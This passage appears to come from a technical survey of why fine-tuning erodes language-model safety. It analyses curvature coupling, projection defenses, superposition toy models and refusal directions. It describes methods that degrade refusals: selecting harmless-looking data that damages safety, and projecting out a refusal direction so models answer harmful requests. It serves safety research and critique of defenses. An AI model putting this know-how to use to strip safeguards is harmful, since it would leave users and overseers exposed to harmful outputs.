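The first term lies almost entirely outside $M$, but the second has a component inside it. The distance into $M$, weighted by sensitivity, is therefore at least

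$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\, t - O(t^3),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Since safety loss grows with the square of this distance, Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^2 t^4$. If the first gradient had overlapped substantially with $M$, the loss would have grown as $t^2$. So on this account an orthogonal start delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. A quantity proportional to $t^4$ reaches only about 6% of its final value halfway through, which is how they explain reports of models that seem stable for several steps and then fail abruptly.

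A case with two variables shows the mechanism. Let $u$ be a harmless direction and $s$ a sensitive one, both starting at zero, with

$$L_{\text{fine-tune}} = -u - c\,u s, \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = \tfrac12 \lambda s^2.$$

At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is $(-1, 0)$, exactly orthogonal to the sensitive direction. Gradient flow then follows $du/dt = 1 + cs$ and $ds/dt = cu$. As soon as $u$ is positive, moving along $s$ also reduces the fine-tuning loss, so the path turns. To leading order $u = t$ and $s = \tfrac12 c t^2$, and the safety loss is

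$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 100$, the safety loss is 0.005 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.08 at $t = 0.4$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen. The orthogonal start does help for a while. Adding a term $-0.1s$ to the fine-tuning loss would give the first gradient a small component in the sensitive direction, and the safety loss at $t = 0.2$ would be 0.045, nine times as large.

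### What changes if every step is projected

This theorem describes a path that starts orthogonal and then follows the gradient freely. Projection methods instead remove the sensitive component from every step. In the two-variable case, this sets $ds/dt$ to zero, so $s$ stays at zero however large $c$ is. With discrete steps, curvature coupling also cannot push the weights into a fixed sensitive subspace, because the sum of steps orthogonal to that subspace is orthogonal to it too.

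Springer and colleagues nevertheless present their second condition as capturing the projection defense, and they call current defenses "fundamentally insufficient". They qualify this by saying that projection fails unless it is continuously updated to follow the sensitive subspace as it changes. This qualification is important because a rotating subspace can cause damage that the curvature coupling theorem does not describe.

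To see this, change the safety loss in the example to

$$L_{\text{safety}} = \tfrac12\lambda\left(s - \tfrac12 \kappa u^2\right)^2.$$

The safe settings now form a curved valley. The sensitive direction is still $s$ at the origin, but further along it is $(-\kappa u, 1)$, so it tilts as $u$ grows. Projecting the original direction out of the update keeps $s$ at zero but lets $u$ grow, so the safety loss is $\lambda\kappa^2 t^4/8$. The loss again grows as the fourth power of $t$, but now entirely because the sensitive direction rotates. The table gives the safety loss at $t = 0.4$ to leading order, with $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 100$ as before.

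| Shape of the safe valley | No projection | Projection off the original direction | Projection off the current direction, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ($\kappa = 0$) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Curves with the free path ($\kappa = 0.5$) | 0.000008 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Curves the other way ($\kappa = -0.5$) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

In the middle row, the free path runs almost exactly along the valley floor, and projecting off the outdated direction does ten thousand times more damage than not projecting. All three parts of the Alignment Instability Condition hold in this row, yet without projection the safety loss grows only as $t^8$. The $t^4$ law therefore doesn't follow from the three parts alone. An appendix to the paper also requires the coupling to outweigh a rotation term, but the main text describes rotation as introducing only constant factors and lower-order corrections. The rotation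 term is of order $t^2$, the same as the drift, and can cancel it.

The last column shows the effect of step size. Refreshing the projection before every step keeps the path tangent to the valley, but each straight step still leaves the curved floor slightly. Taking forty steps instead of four would reduce the loss from 0.005 to 0.00005. Some safety methods refresh their subspace during training.

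The widely used optimizer Adam can also turn a gradient that is orthogonal to a protected direction into an update that is not, because it rescales each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. For example, if the protected direction is $(1, 2)$, a projected gradient of $(2, -1)$ is orthogonal to it, but Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, -1)$, which is not. To prevent this, developers have to project the update that Adam produces.

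*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defense that multiplies each weight update by a matrix that keeps only the directions in which a layer's activations on harmful prompts have very little variance. This is orthogonality in sense (c), so an exact version at every layer would protect the stored prompts regardless of rotation. In practice, the method allows directions whose eigenvalues are small but not zero, and it can only use the harmful prompts that its developers collected. Both limitations are more plausible causes of failure for this defense than the curvature coupling in Springer and colleagues' theorem.

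A later abstract, co-authored by Springer, describes sufficient conditions under which "static first-order protection can fail", which is closer to what the mathematics supports. The abstract appears under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), which evidently belongs to a different paper.

Another option is to limit the whole displacement instead of its starting direction. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, define a safe region as the set of updates $\delta$ for which $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ stays below a budget. In the original two-variable case, a budget of 0.005 would stop the free path at $t = 0.2$. But if the region uses the Fisher matrix at the starting weights, it does not limit $u$ and would not account for the damage from a curved valley.

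### Evidence that the protected geometry moves

The argument about rotation matters only if the relevant directions turn appreciably during real training. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models from the Llama and Qwen families for ten passes through a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. They re-estimated the refusal direction at each checkpoint and compared it with the original. In all three models, the direction turned steadily away from the original, changing most early in training, and it consistently drifted strongly in the deeper layers.

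They then added a penalty for changes in each training token's activation along the original refusal direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which suggests that the drift contributes to the loss. A stronger penalty made the model safer still but worse at the new task. The refusal direction lies in activation space, though, so its rotation is only indirect evidence about the Fisher subspace in weight space. *RefusalGuard* also distinguishes rotation of the refusal subspace from movement of harmful prompts' activations out of it, and either could weaken refusals without the other.

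Measurements of the path in weight space fit the quadratic-drift account less well. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 everyday instructions from the Dolly dataset. They measured how far the weights moved along "danger" directions, which are the weight changes produced by training the same model on harmful data. The movement reached 6.0 while a safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0.

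Under quadratic drift, movement along a sensitive direction should start slowly and speed up. In this run it was fastest at the start, which would be expected if the first updates already overlapped with the danger directions. The comparison is imperfect because those directions may not lie in the Fisher subspace, and a changing learning rate also affects the speed. The delayed collapse looks more like a model leaving a region where moderate changes do little harm.

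### Springer and colleagues' experiments

Springer and colleagues tested their account by fine-tuning two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They then gave each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Full, Qwen | Full, Llama | LoRA, Qwen | LoRA, Llama |
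|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
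| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The selected Alpaca examples came from earlier work that used gradient matching to find harmless-looking data that damages safety. Full fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, but with LoRA, Llama's harmfulness stayed at its original level after training on summaries or school mathematics. The paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is therefore slightly too strong.

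To relate these results to geometry, they computed an overlap score for each weight matrix:

$$\text{OS} = (R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)).$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)$ lists the entries of the weight change as one vector, and $R$ is a random projection that compresses it to 4,096 numbers. $F$ was estimated in the same compressed space from gradients on 100 safe answers. Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored substantially lower. The selected Alpaca examples' scores weren't clearly different from those of the ordinary datasets, even though training on these examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. The low overlap scores for ordinary data also fit poorly with Qwen's harmfulness score of 3.42 after full fine-tuning on GSM8K.

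Under LoRA, the score was not as clearly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before training less informative. They also suggest that LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling, which the score does not measure.

Even the positive result tests only part of the theory. The score uses the finished weight change, so a developer can compute it only after fine-tuning. It also increases with the square of the update's length, so a dataset that moves the weights further can score higher even if the update points no more toward $M$. No experiment measured $\gamma$, which required too much computation, or checked whether safety loss grows as $t^4$. The eigenvalues of the estimated Fisher matrix fell off sharply, as the first condition requires, but a matrix built from 100 gradients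 can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

### Curvature in the late layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also find that sensitivity is concentrated. In their starting model, the largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured Fisher total for refusals and 27% for science questions. But they disagree with Springer and colleagues, who describe alignment as lying in sharply curved directions. Further safety training on about 10,000 examples made the safety geometry flatter, reducing the largest refusal eigenvalues by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers.

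Fine-tuning the safety-trained model on 100 Alpaca examples reversed some of this. In the output matrix of the final layer's feed-forward network, the largest refusal eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold, compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions. The middle layers became flatter still. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disrupts a late "routing" step that turns detection of a harmful request into a refusal.

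The rise in curvature may be partly a symptom of lost refusals. The Fisher estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal text, and this gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of that text. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the gradient with respect to the token's own score rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the squared gradient becomes a hundred times larger. Safety training would therefore lower the estimate, and any loss of refusals would raise it again, whether or not curvature had caused the loss.

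Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But only a normalization and the conversion to word scores come after that activation, so we would expect nearly complete recovery wherever the damage began. The ease with which refusals returned supports their account better. After the model was trained on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, back to 0%. In the model with the most safety training, forcing the answer to begin with an apology reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights.

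Their test of gradient conflict bears more directly on orthogonality. They ranked Alpaca examples by the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and a gradient from harmful data, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 with the lowest similarity. Across three versions of the model, the attack success rate rose from 0–6% to 53–55%, compared with 63–83% after training on random examples. Choosing data with little initial overlap therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent most of it. Second-order drift would produce this pattern, but so would remaining first-order overlap, because the lowest-ranked examples need not be orthogonal to the safety-relevant directions.

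The training recipe was also rather destructive. Full fine-tuning of the standard Llama model on 100 Alpaca examples lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA kept the MMLU score above 65%. It also protected refusals well at first, but the attack success rate rose from 2.4% after 100 examples to 44.8% after 5,000. Restricting the updates slowed the damage, but much of it still accumulated with longer training.

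### When changes outside the training data are unavoidable

Springer and colleagues study a path that begins with almost no overlap, while *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, covers the case where overlap is present from the start. It proves a lower bound on spillover after training on a few examples. Spillover here means half the average squared change in a model's outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs, which could be harmful requests.

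The bound depends on the span of the output gradients at the fine-tuning examples, called the tangent space. With $J(x)$ again standing for the matrix of output gradients at an input $x$, let $K$ be the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)$ over the evaluation inputs. The overlap $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ is the smallest root-mean-square change, to first order, that a unit movement within the tangent space can make to the evaluation outputs. Formally, $\gamma_{\text{ov}}^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ restricted to that space. With the outputs at their ordinary scale, the theorem states that

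$$\text{spillover} \ge c'\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{ov}}\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $c'$ is a positive constant, $r_0$ lists the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly a movement of the weights can change the outputs on those examples.

In the proof, the weights must move at least about $\lVert r_0\rVert/(2\sigma_{\max})$ to correct errors of size $\lVert r_0\rVert$. If the corrections are small and the output gradients change slowly, almost all of that movement stays within the initial tangent space. Each unit of movement then changes the evaluation outputs by at least $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$. This lower bound applies to whichever update fits the examples. That is a stronger conclusion than Cosentino's $\varepsilon(S)$ supports, since $\varepsilon(S)$ is the largest such change within a space of permitted updates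 and shows only that some update is damaging.

Suppose a model with output $w^\top x$ is fine-tuned on one example, $x = (1, 0)$, where its output has to rise by 1. Gradient descent adds $(1, 0)$ to $w$. This raises the output by 0.6 on the evaluation input $(0.6, 0.8)$ and doesn't change it on $(0, 1)$. A smaller update would change the output on $(0.6, 0.8)$ less, but the model would only partly learn the example.

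Awasthi and colleagues tested the prediction on small synthetic models. They drew fine-tuning and evaluation inputs from two six-dimensional subspaces of an 80-dimensional space and varied how many directions the subspaces shared. As the number of shared directions rose from zero to six, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in a linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in a small attention network. Penalizing movement away from the original weights substantially reduced that movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* similarly reports that fine-tuning runs with comparable total movement can differ widely in how much general ability they retain.

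The theorem is harder to apply to a language model. It assumes squared loss, while language models usually train on the log-probability of the next token. It also assumes far fewer fine-tuning outputs than weights. If every vocabulary score at every token counts as an output, a hundred answers of a hundred tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000, have a billion outputs, about as many as a small language model has weights. The bound also weakens as examples are added, because a single direction in the tangent space that doesn't change the evaluation outputs makes $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$ zero.

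## What toy models show about features that share dimensions

The spillover bound of Awasthi and colleagues is large only when training on new data moves the weights in directions that also matter for the old outputs. Superposition is a reason to expect such overlap, because an update that changes how a layer handles one feature usually changes how it handles other features whose directions are not orthogonal to that feature's direction. This effect is hard to study in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the model's features. Researchers therefore use toy models, very small networks trained on artificial data, where they choose the features and can inspect each feature's direction.

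### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the best-known model of this kind. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input into a hidden vector $h$ with only $m$ entries and then tries to reconstruct the input:

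$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, weighting each feature's error by its importance $I_i$.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's reading of feature $i$ is

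$$w_i^\top h = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, x_j.$$

The sum is the interference. Another feature contributes nothing to it if that feature is inactive or its direction is orthogonal to $w_i$.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i^\top w_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network of this kind never gains by representing more than $m$ features. It represents the $m$ most important ones at right angles and drops the others.

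With the ReLU, if only feature $i$ is active, at value 1, its effect on feature $j$ adds $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top w_j + b_j)^2$ to the loss. Negative overlap then adds nothing, and a slightly negative bias also removes the effect of small positive overlap. Most of the remaining loss from overlap comes from inputs with several active features, which are rare if the features are sparse.

Shi and colleagues work out a case with two features and one dimension that shows how much sparsity matters. The features have directions $1$ and $-1$, and each is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network recovers both correctly unless they are on together and cancel out, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature exactly and treating the other as always off gives an expected squared error of $p$. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 when they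 share the dimension and 0.05 when one is dropped.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

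In a smaller experiment with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The best arrangement switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, giving it the whole dimension, and having both features share it. They compare these switches to a phase change in physics.

They also trained larger networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To describe the results, they measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself,

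$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i^\top w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Different shapes often lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interfered with only a few others. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is partly peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues point out that a related model with a different loss can form one large block of overlapping features instead.

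### Projection in a pentagon

The pentagon is small enough to work out exactly what projection does. Take five features with unit directions $v_1$ to $v_5$ at intervals of 72°. Neighbors have an inner product of 0.309, and features two places apart have an inner product of −0.809. Call feature 1 safety, and suppose that fine-tuning shifts the hidden vector by one unit along feature 2. The shift raises the safety reading by 0.309, so a projection method would replace $v_2$ with

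$$v_2 - 0.309\,v_1.$$

This leaves the safety reading unchanged. But the inner product of $v_1$ and $v_3$ is −0.809, so subtracting $0.309\,v_1$ adds 0.25 to the reading of feature 3, which now rises by 0.559 instead of 0.309.

| Shift of the hidden vector | Feature 1 (safety) | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along feature 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
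| With feature 1 projected out | 0 | 0.905 | 0.559 | −0.559 | −0.905 |
| Projected, then lengthened to restore the effect on feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.618 | −0.618 | −1 |

For a pentagon, the squares of the changes in the five readings add up to 2.5 times the squared length of the shift, whatever its direction. Projection can therefore redistribute the interference but can't remove it. If fine-tuning needs the full effect on feature 2, projection raises the total squared change in the other four readings from 1.5 to 1.76. Rearranging the features wouldn't help much either, because the pentagon already has the lowest possible total squared overlap. Shi and colleagues give this lower bound as $n(n-m)/m$ for $n$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions.

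Projection can also make interference too strong for the network to filter out. Suppose every feature has a bias of −0.309, just enough to cancel the effect of one fully active neighbor. If the hidden vector starts at zero, the original shift registers only as feature 2, but the projected shift also registers as feature 3, with a reading of 0.25.

The same numbers apply to weight updates. If the next layer receives $v_2$ as its input, one gradient step changes that layer's weights by $\delta v_2^\top$, where $\delta$ depends on the error. This changes the layer's response to $v_1$ by $0.309\,\delta$. Projecting $v_1$ out of the update satisfies sense (c) for the safety feature, but it increases the change in the response to $v_3$ from $0.309\,\delta$ to $0.559\,\delta$.

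If feature 3 also matters for safety, protecting it along with feature 1 stops the layer from learning anything. $v_1$ and $v_3$ are not parallel, so in two dimensions only the zero vector is orthogonal to both. The same is true of any two features of the pentagon, so protecting two of them protects all five.

### When the null space is empty

The argument generalizes to any layer. Put the protected feature directions in the columns of a matrix $V$. An update that leaves the layer's response to all of them unchanged must satisfy

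$$\Delta W\, V = 0,$$

so every row of $\Delta W$ must be orthogonal to every protected feature. In a layer with $m$ inputs, the permitted rows form a space of dimension $m - \mathrm{rank}(V)$. If the protected features span the layer's input space, this dimension is zero and $\Delta W$ must be zero. People call the null space empty in this case, although strictly it still contains the zero vector.

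Peng and Vidal observed that protecting earlier activations can use up all of a layer's dimensions in the same way. With superposition, protecting a small share of the features is enough to do this. If a layer 4,096 numbers wide represents a million features, protecting any 4,096 linearly independent ones also freezes the layer's response to the other 996,000 or so.

Learning becomes difficult well before that point. Suppose the features have random directions and a developer protects 4,000 of them, which leaves 96 free dimensions. An unprotected feature's direction keeps only about 15% of its length when projected onto those dimensions, so an update has to be about 6.5 times as long to have the same effect on that feature. The remaining parts of two unprotected features also have a typical cosine of 0.10, compared with 0.016 before, so changing one unprotected feature disturbs the others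 about six times as much.

Like GPM, *SPACE-LoRA* (2026) protects only a selected set of directions, which leaves some room for learning but no longer guarantees that old outputs stay exactly the same. After every optimizer step, it removes those directions from the adapter's input-side factor, so the adapter's output is exactly zero for any input in the protected subspace.

### When overlap does little harm

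The problem is smaller in wide layers than in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.016. Projecting one feature out of a shift then changes the effect on a third feature by the product of two such cosines, or about 0.0002, compared with 0.25 in the pentagon. Protecting one feature in a wide layer should therefore barely change the effects on other features if its overlaps with them are no larger than random.

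The harm depends on how many features overlap, how strongly, and how often they are active together. Suppose a million features are spread evenly through 4,096 dimensions. By Shi and colleagues' bound, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others sum to about 243. If all the others were active at value 1 and the overlaps had random signs, the interference would be about 16, far larger than the feature's own reading of 1. If only one in ten thousand were active, the interference would be about 0.16, which a bias could mostly remove. But if the overlaps with those hundred or so active features all had the same sign, the interference would be about 1.6, enough to change the result.

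In the toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that features that are often active together tend to get orthogonal directions, while those that are rarely active together tend to get opposite ones. This is efficient for the original data because the ReLU removes negative interference from an inactive feature's reading. But it could become a weakness if fine-tuning changes which features occur together. In the pentagon, if safety is fully active and feature 3 becomes fully active too, the safety reading falls from 1 to 0.191. A network could then fail to detect the safety feature even though its direction has not changed.

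This effect could also mislead a developer who studies too narrow a set of prompts. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, with the features in each set always active together, each set got its own nearly orthogonal directions. The two sets had to overlap, but someone who tested inputs from only one set would see almost no superposition. Similarly, a developer who records activations only on harmful requests might find neatly separated features and miss their overlap with features that ordinary requests activate.

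Attackers can also look for inputs that ordinary data rarely contain. Elhage and colleagues made small changes to inputs that exploited the overlaps between features. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Interference that hardly affects average performance can still matter for safety.

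### Toy models of forgetting

Elhage and colleagues studied how a network arranges features when it learns them all together, whereas a fine-tuned model learns new behavior after the old features are in place. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyze this case with a model that encodes known features and then reads them. If $f(x)$ lists the feature values on input $x$, the columns $\phi_i$ of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors, and $u$ is the readout for a task, the output is

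$$\hat y(x) = u^\top \Phi f(x).$$

Forgetting can happen in two ways. A feature vector can lose its share of the layer's capacity by shrinking or turning toward other features, and later layers can't fully recover what is lost. The vector can also change while an old readout stays the same, so the two no longer match. Adjusting the readout can repair this mismatch if the feature has kept its capacity.

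Masip and colleagues derive the average change in a feature vector when the model trains on a new task with target $y$. Their result simplifies to

$$\Delta \phi_i = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)\, f_i(x)\big]\, u,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the average runs over the new task's data. If feature $i$ is never active on the new task, $f_i(x)$ is always zero and the feature vector doesn't change. If it is active, any correlation between its activity and the model's errors moves the vector along $u$. The damage is worst when the old and new tasks need the feature to push the output in opposite directions.

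In this model, tasks with disjoint sets of features don't interfere, even if the features' directions overlap heavily. This is because each gradient step changes $\Phi$ by a matrix of the form $\delta f(x)^\top$, which gives zero on any old input that shares no active features with the new inputs. The data here satisfy sense (c) without any projection. Masip and colleagues add that weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the weights at every training step, can still make inactive features fade.

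Depth weakens this protection. When Masip and colleagues added more layers to the encoder, the model forgot old tasks to some extent even when the tasks used disjoint features. This may be because the first layer maps separate features to overlapping directions, as in the pentagon. The inputs to the second layer are then no longer orthogonal, so updating that layer for one feature also changes its response to others.

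The number of readouts also affects how much a feature vector can change. At any step, one new readout can move the vector only along that readout's direction, leaving $m-1$ dimensions unchanged. With $p$ linearly independent readouts, only $m-p$ dimensions are sure to stay unchanged. In experiments where all features were active on every task but each task needed only some of them, adding readouts increased both forgetting and the loss of capacity. In a language model, very many later computations read from each layer, so we might expect this guarantee to cover few dimensions.

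Masip and colleagues also tested their account on a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, which learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time. They estimated its features with a crosscoder, a tool that matches features across versions of a model. Accuracy on old classes fell, although the overlap between important features stayed fairly stable. The feature vectors had mostly shrunk. Rebuilding the readouts to match the new vectors restored accuracy only on the first pair of classes. Keeping the features at right angles would not have prevented the shrinking, since a vector can shrink without changing direction. But the experiment was small, and a variant in which the classifier had to choose among all the classes showed more overlap.

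A feature's strength also matters in the experiments of Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They generated artificial signals from known features and trained a network on one group of features after another, mixing in stored examples from earlier groups. For each feature, they tracked the length of its vector and its total squared overlap with the others, then fitted an equation for how the length changed over time.

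Vectors shrank most when they were already short and overlapped heavily with others. Longer vectors were fairly stable even with a lot of overlap. Sparser features overlapped more but also tended to have longer vectors, so more superposition didn't always mean more forgetting. If this held in language models, a fine-tuned model might keep its strong representation of a common kind of harmful request but lose its weak representation of a rare kind.

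It is too early to rely on that prediction. Wasilewski and colleagues measured the length of feature vectors, not accuracy, and a vector can keep its length while turning away from the direction that later layers read. The terms in the fitted equation also varied between runs, although the general pattern persisted. Because training continued to include old examples, the results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which often includes no safety data.

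### From shared features to shared weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note on preliminary results, argues that if the activations of two successive layers hold features in superposition, the weights connecting those features must be in superposition too. Some of these connections are useful, while others are by-products of representing many features in few dimensions.

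One toy model example is a clear case against independent updates. Two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the next layer doubles both with a single weight equal to 2. If fine-tuning changes the weight to 3 in order to triple one feature, it triples the other as well. Because there is only one weight, there is no orthogonal direction to move in.

In larger networks, circuits (sets of weights that each carry out one computation) can partially share weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) describe circuits as being in superposition when they share parameters and, more generally, when their directions in weight space are not orthogonal. They trained a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs to compute fixed mixtures of its inputs. Their method looks for a set of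 weight directions such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct the gradient for any given input. It found ten directions, each strongly associated with one input feature, and the mixing coefficients derived from these directions correlated closely with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$).

A simple calculation shows how overlap between features relates to overlap between circuits. Suppose the circuit for feature $i$ reads the hidden direction $v_i$ and writes the output pattern $a_i$, so that it contributes $a_i v_i^\top$ to the output weights. The inner product of two such contributions is

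$$\langle a_i v_i^\top,\; a_j v_j^\top\rangle = (a_i^\top a_j)(v_i^\top v_j).$$

In Elhage and colleagues' model, each circuit writes to its own output, so $a_i^\top a_j$ is zero and the circuits are orthogonal in weight space even though the features overlap. But when only feature 1 is active in the pentagon, strengthening the output weights of circuit 2 by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ adds $0.309\,\varepsilon$ to output 2 before the bias and the ReLU. Here too, (a) holds but doesn't protect the other feature's inputs from the change. In the network that computes mixtures, different circuits write to many of the same outputs, so the circuits are generally not orthogonal.

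Chrisman and colleagues also changed the weights along individual directions. In the model with five features and two dimensions, each change mainly affected inputs with the corresponding feature active and had a small effect on inputs that interfered with it. They repeated this in a deeper network trained to square each of its inputs. Large changes began to affect unrelated inputs, but the intended effect remained much larger. Fairly selective changes are therefore possible in networks whose features share weights, if the inputs are sparse and the changes are not too large.

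### Making room for one feature

Some researchers try to rearrange the features instead of changing the update. One approach gives a single important feature its own dimension and leaves the others in superposition. During further training, it adds random noise along the chosen feature's direction whenever the hidden vector partly overlaps with that direction. Features that overlap with the chosen one become harder to reconstruct, so training rotates them away from it.

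Making one feature in the pentagon orthogonal to the others leaves them a single axis, which can hold only one opposite pair, so two of the other four features disappear. The loss should be much smaller in a wide layer, where one dimension is a tiny part of the total. The method works in toy models with up to 1,600 features if they are very sparse, but it fails once more than about one feature is active per input on average. Noise along the chosen direction then interferes with reconstructing the features that are active alongside it. A sentence in a language model presumably activates many features at once, so this limitation is serious.

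Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, try a broader version in language models. They use a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list, and add a penalty that makes the listed directions almost orthogonal. Performance on the target dataset stayed essentially unchanged. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the loss of features that the dataset rarely needs, some of which may be relevant to safety.

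### Applying these results to language models

A guarantee has to hold in every case, so one small counterexample refutes the general claim that orthogonal updates leave other behaviors unchanged. Toy models are much less informative about how much such updates affect other behaviors in a language model. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalize to real networks.

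Toy models differ from language models in several ways that could matter. The basic ones use independent features that are all equally sparse, while some properties of text are thousands of times more common than others and many occur together. Toy models also have to reconstruct every feature, whereas a language model only has to predict text and may ignore much of the information in its activations. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some concepts in trained language models lie along curves or need several dimensions, so protecting one direction per concept might miss part of those concepts.

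None of these toy models refuse requests, either. Labeling one corner of a pentagon "safety" makes the geometry easier to follow, but refusal in a language model can depend on many features across many layers, and a moderate change in one feature's reading might not change the final answer. Researchers have to study trained language models to judge the risk, estimating how many features overlap with those that drive refusals, how strongly they overlap, and how often they are active on the same prompts.

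## What measurements inside language models show about feature overlap and refusal

In a trained language model, researchers can estimate a few feature directions, intervene on one and see what else changes. They have done this most thoroughly for refusal. The measurements mostly concern orthogonality in sense (d), between directions in activation space, so they bear on weight updates only indirectly. But if one of two orthogonal activation directions depends on the other, we have little reason to expect that a weight update directly affecting only one will leave the other unchanged.

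### One refusal direction or several

Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones, which they call a difference in means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extracted one such vector from each of several chat models. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions, and projecting it out made them answer harmful ones they had refused. They concluded that this one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing the direction works as a measurement because if an output changes when a component is missing, that component contributed to the output.

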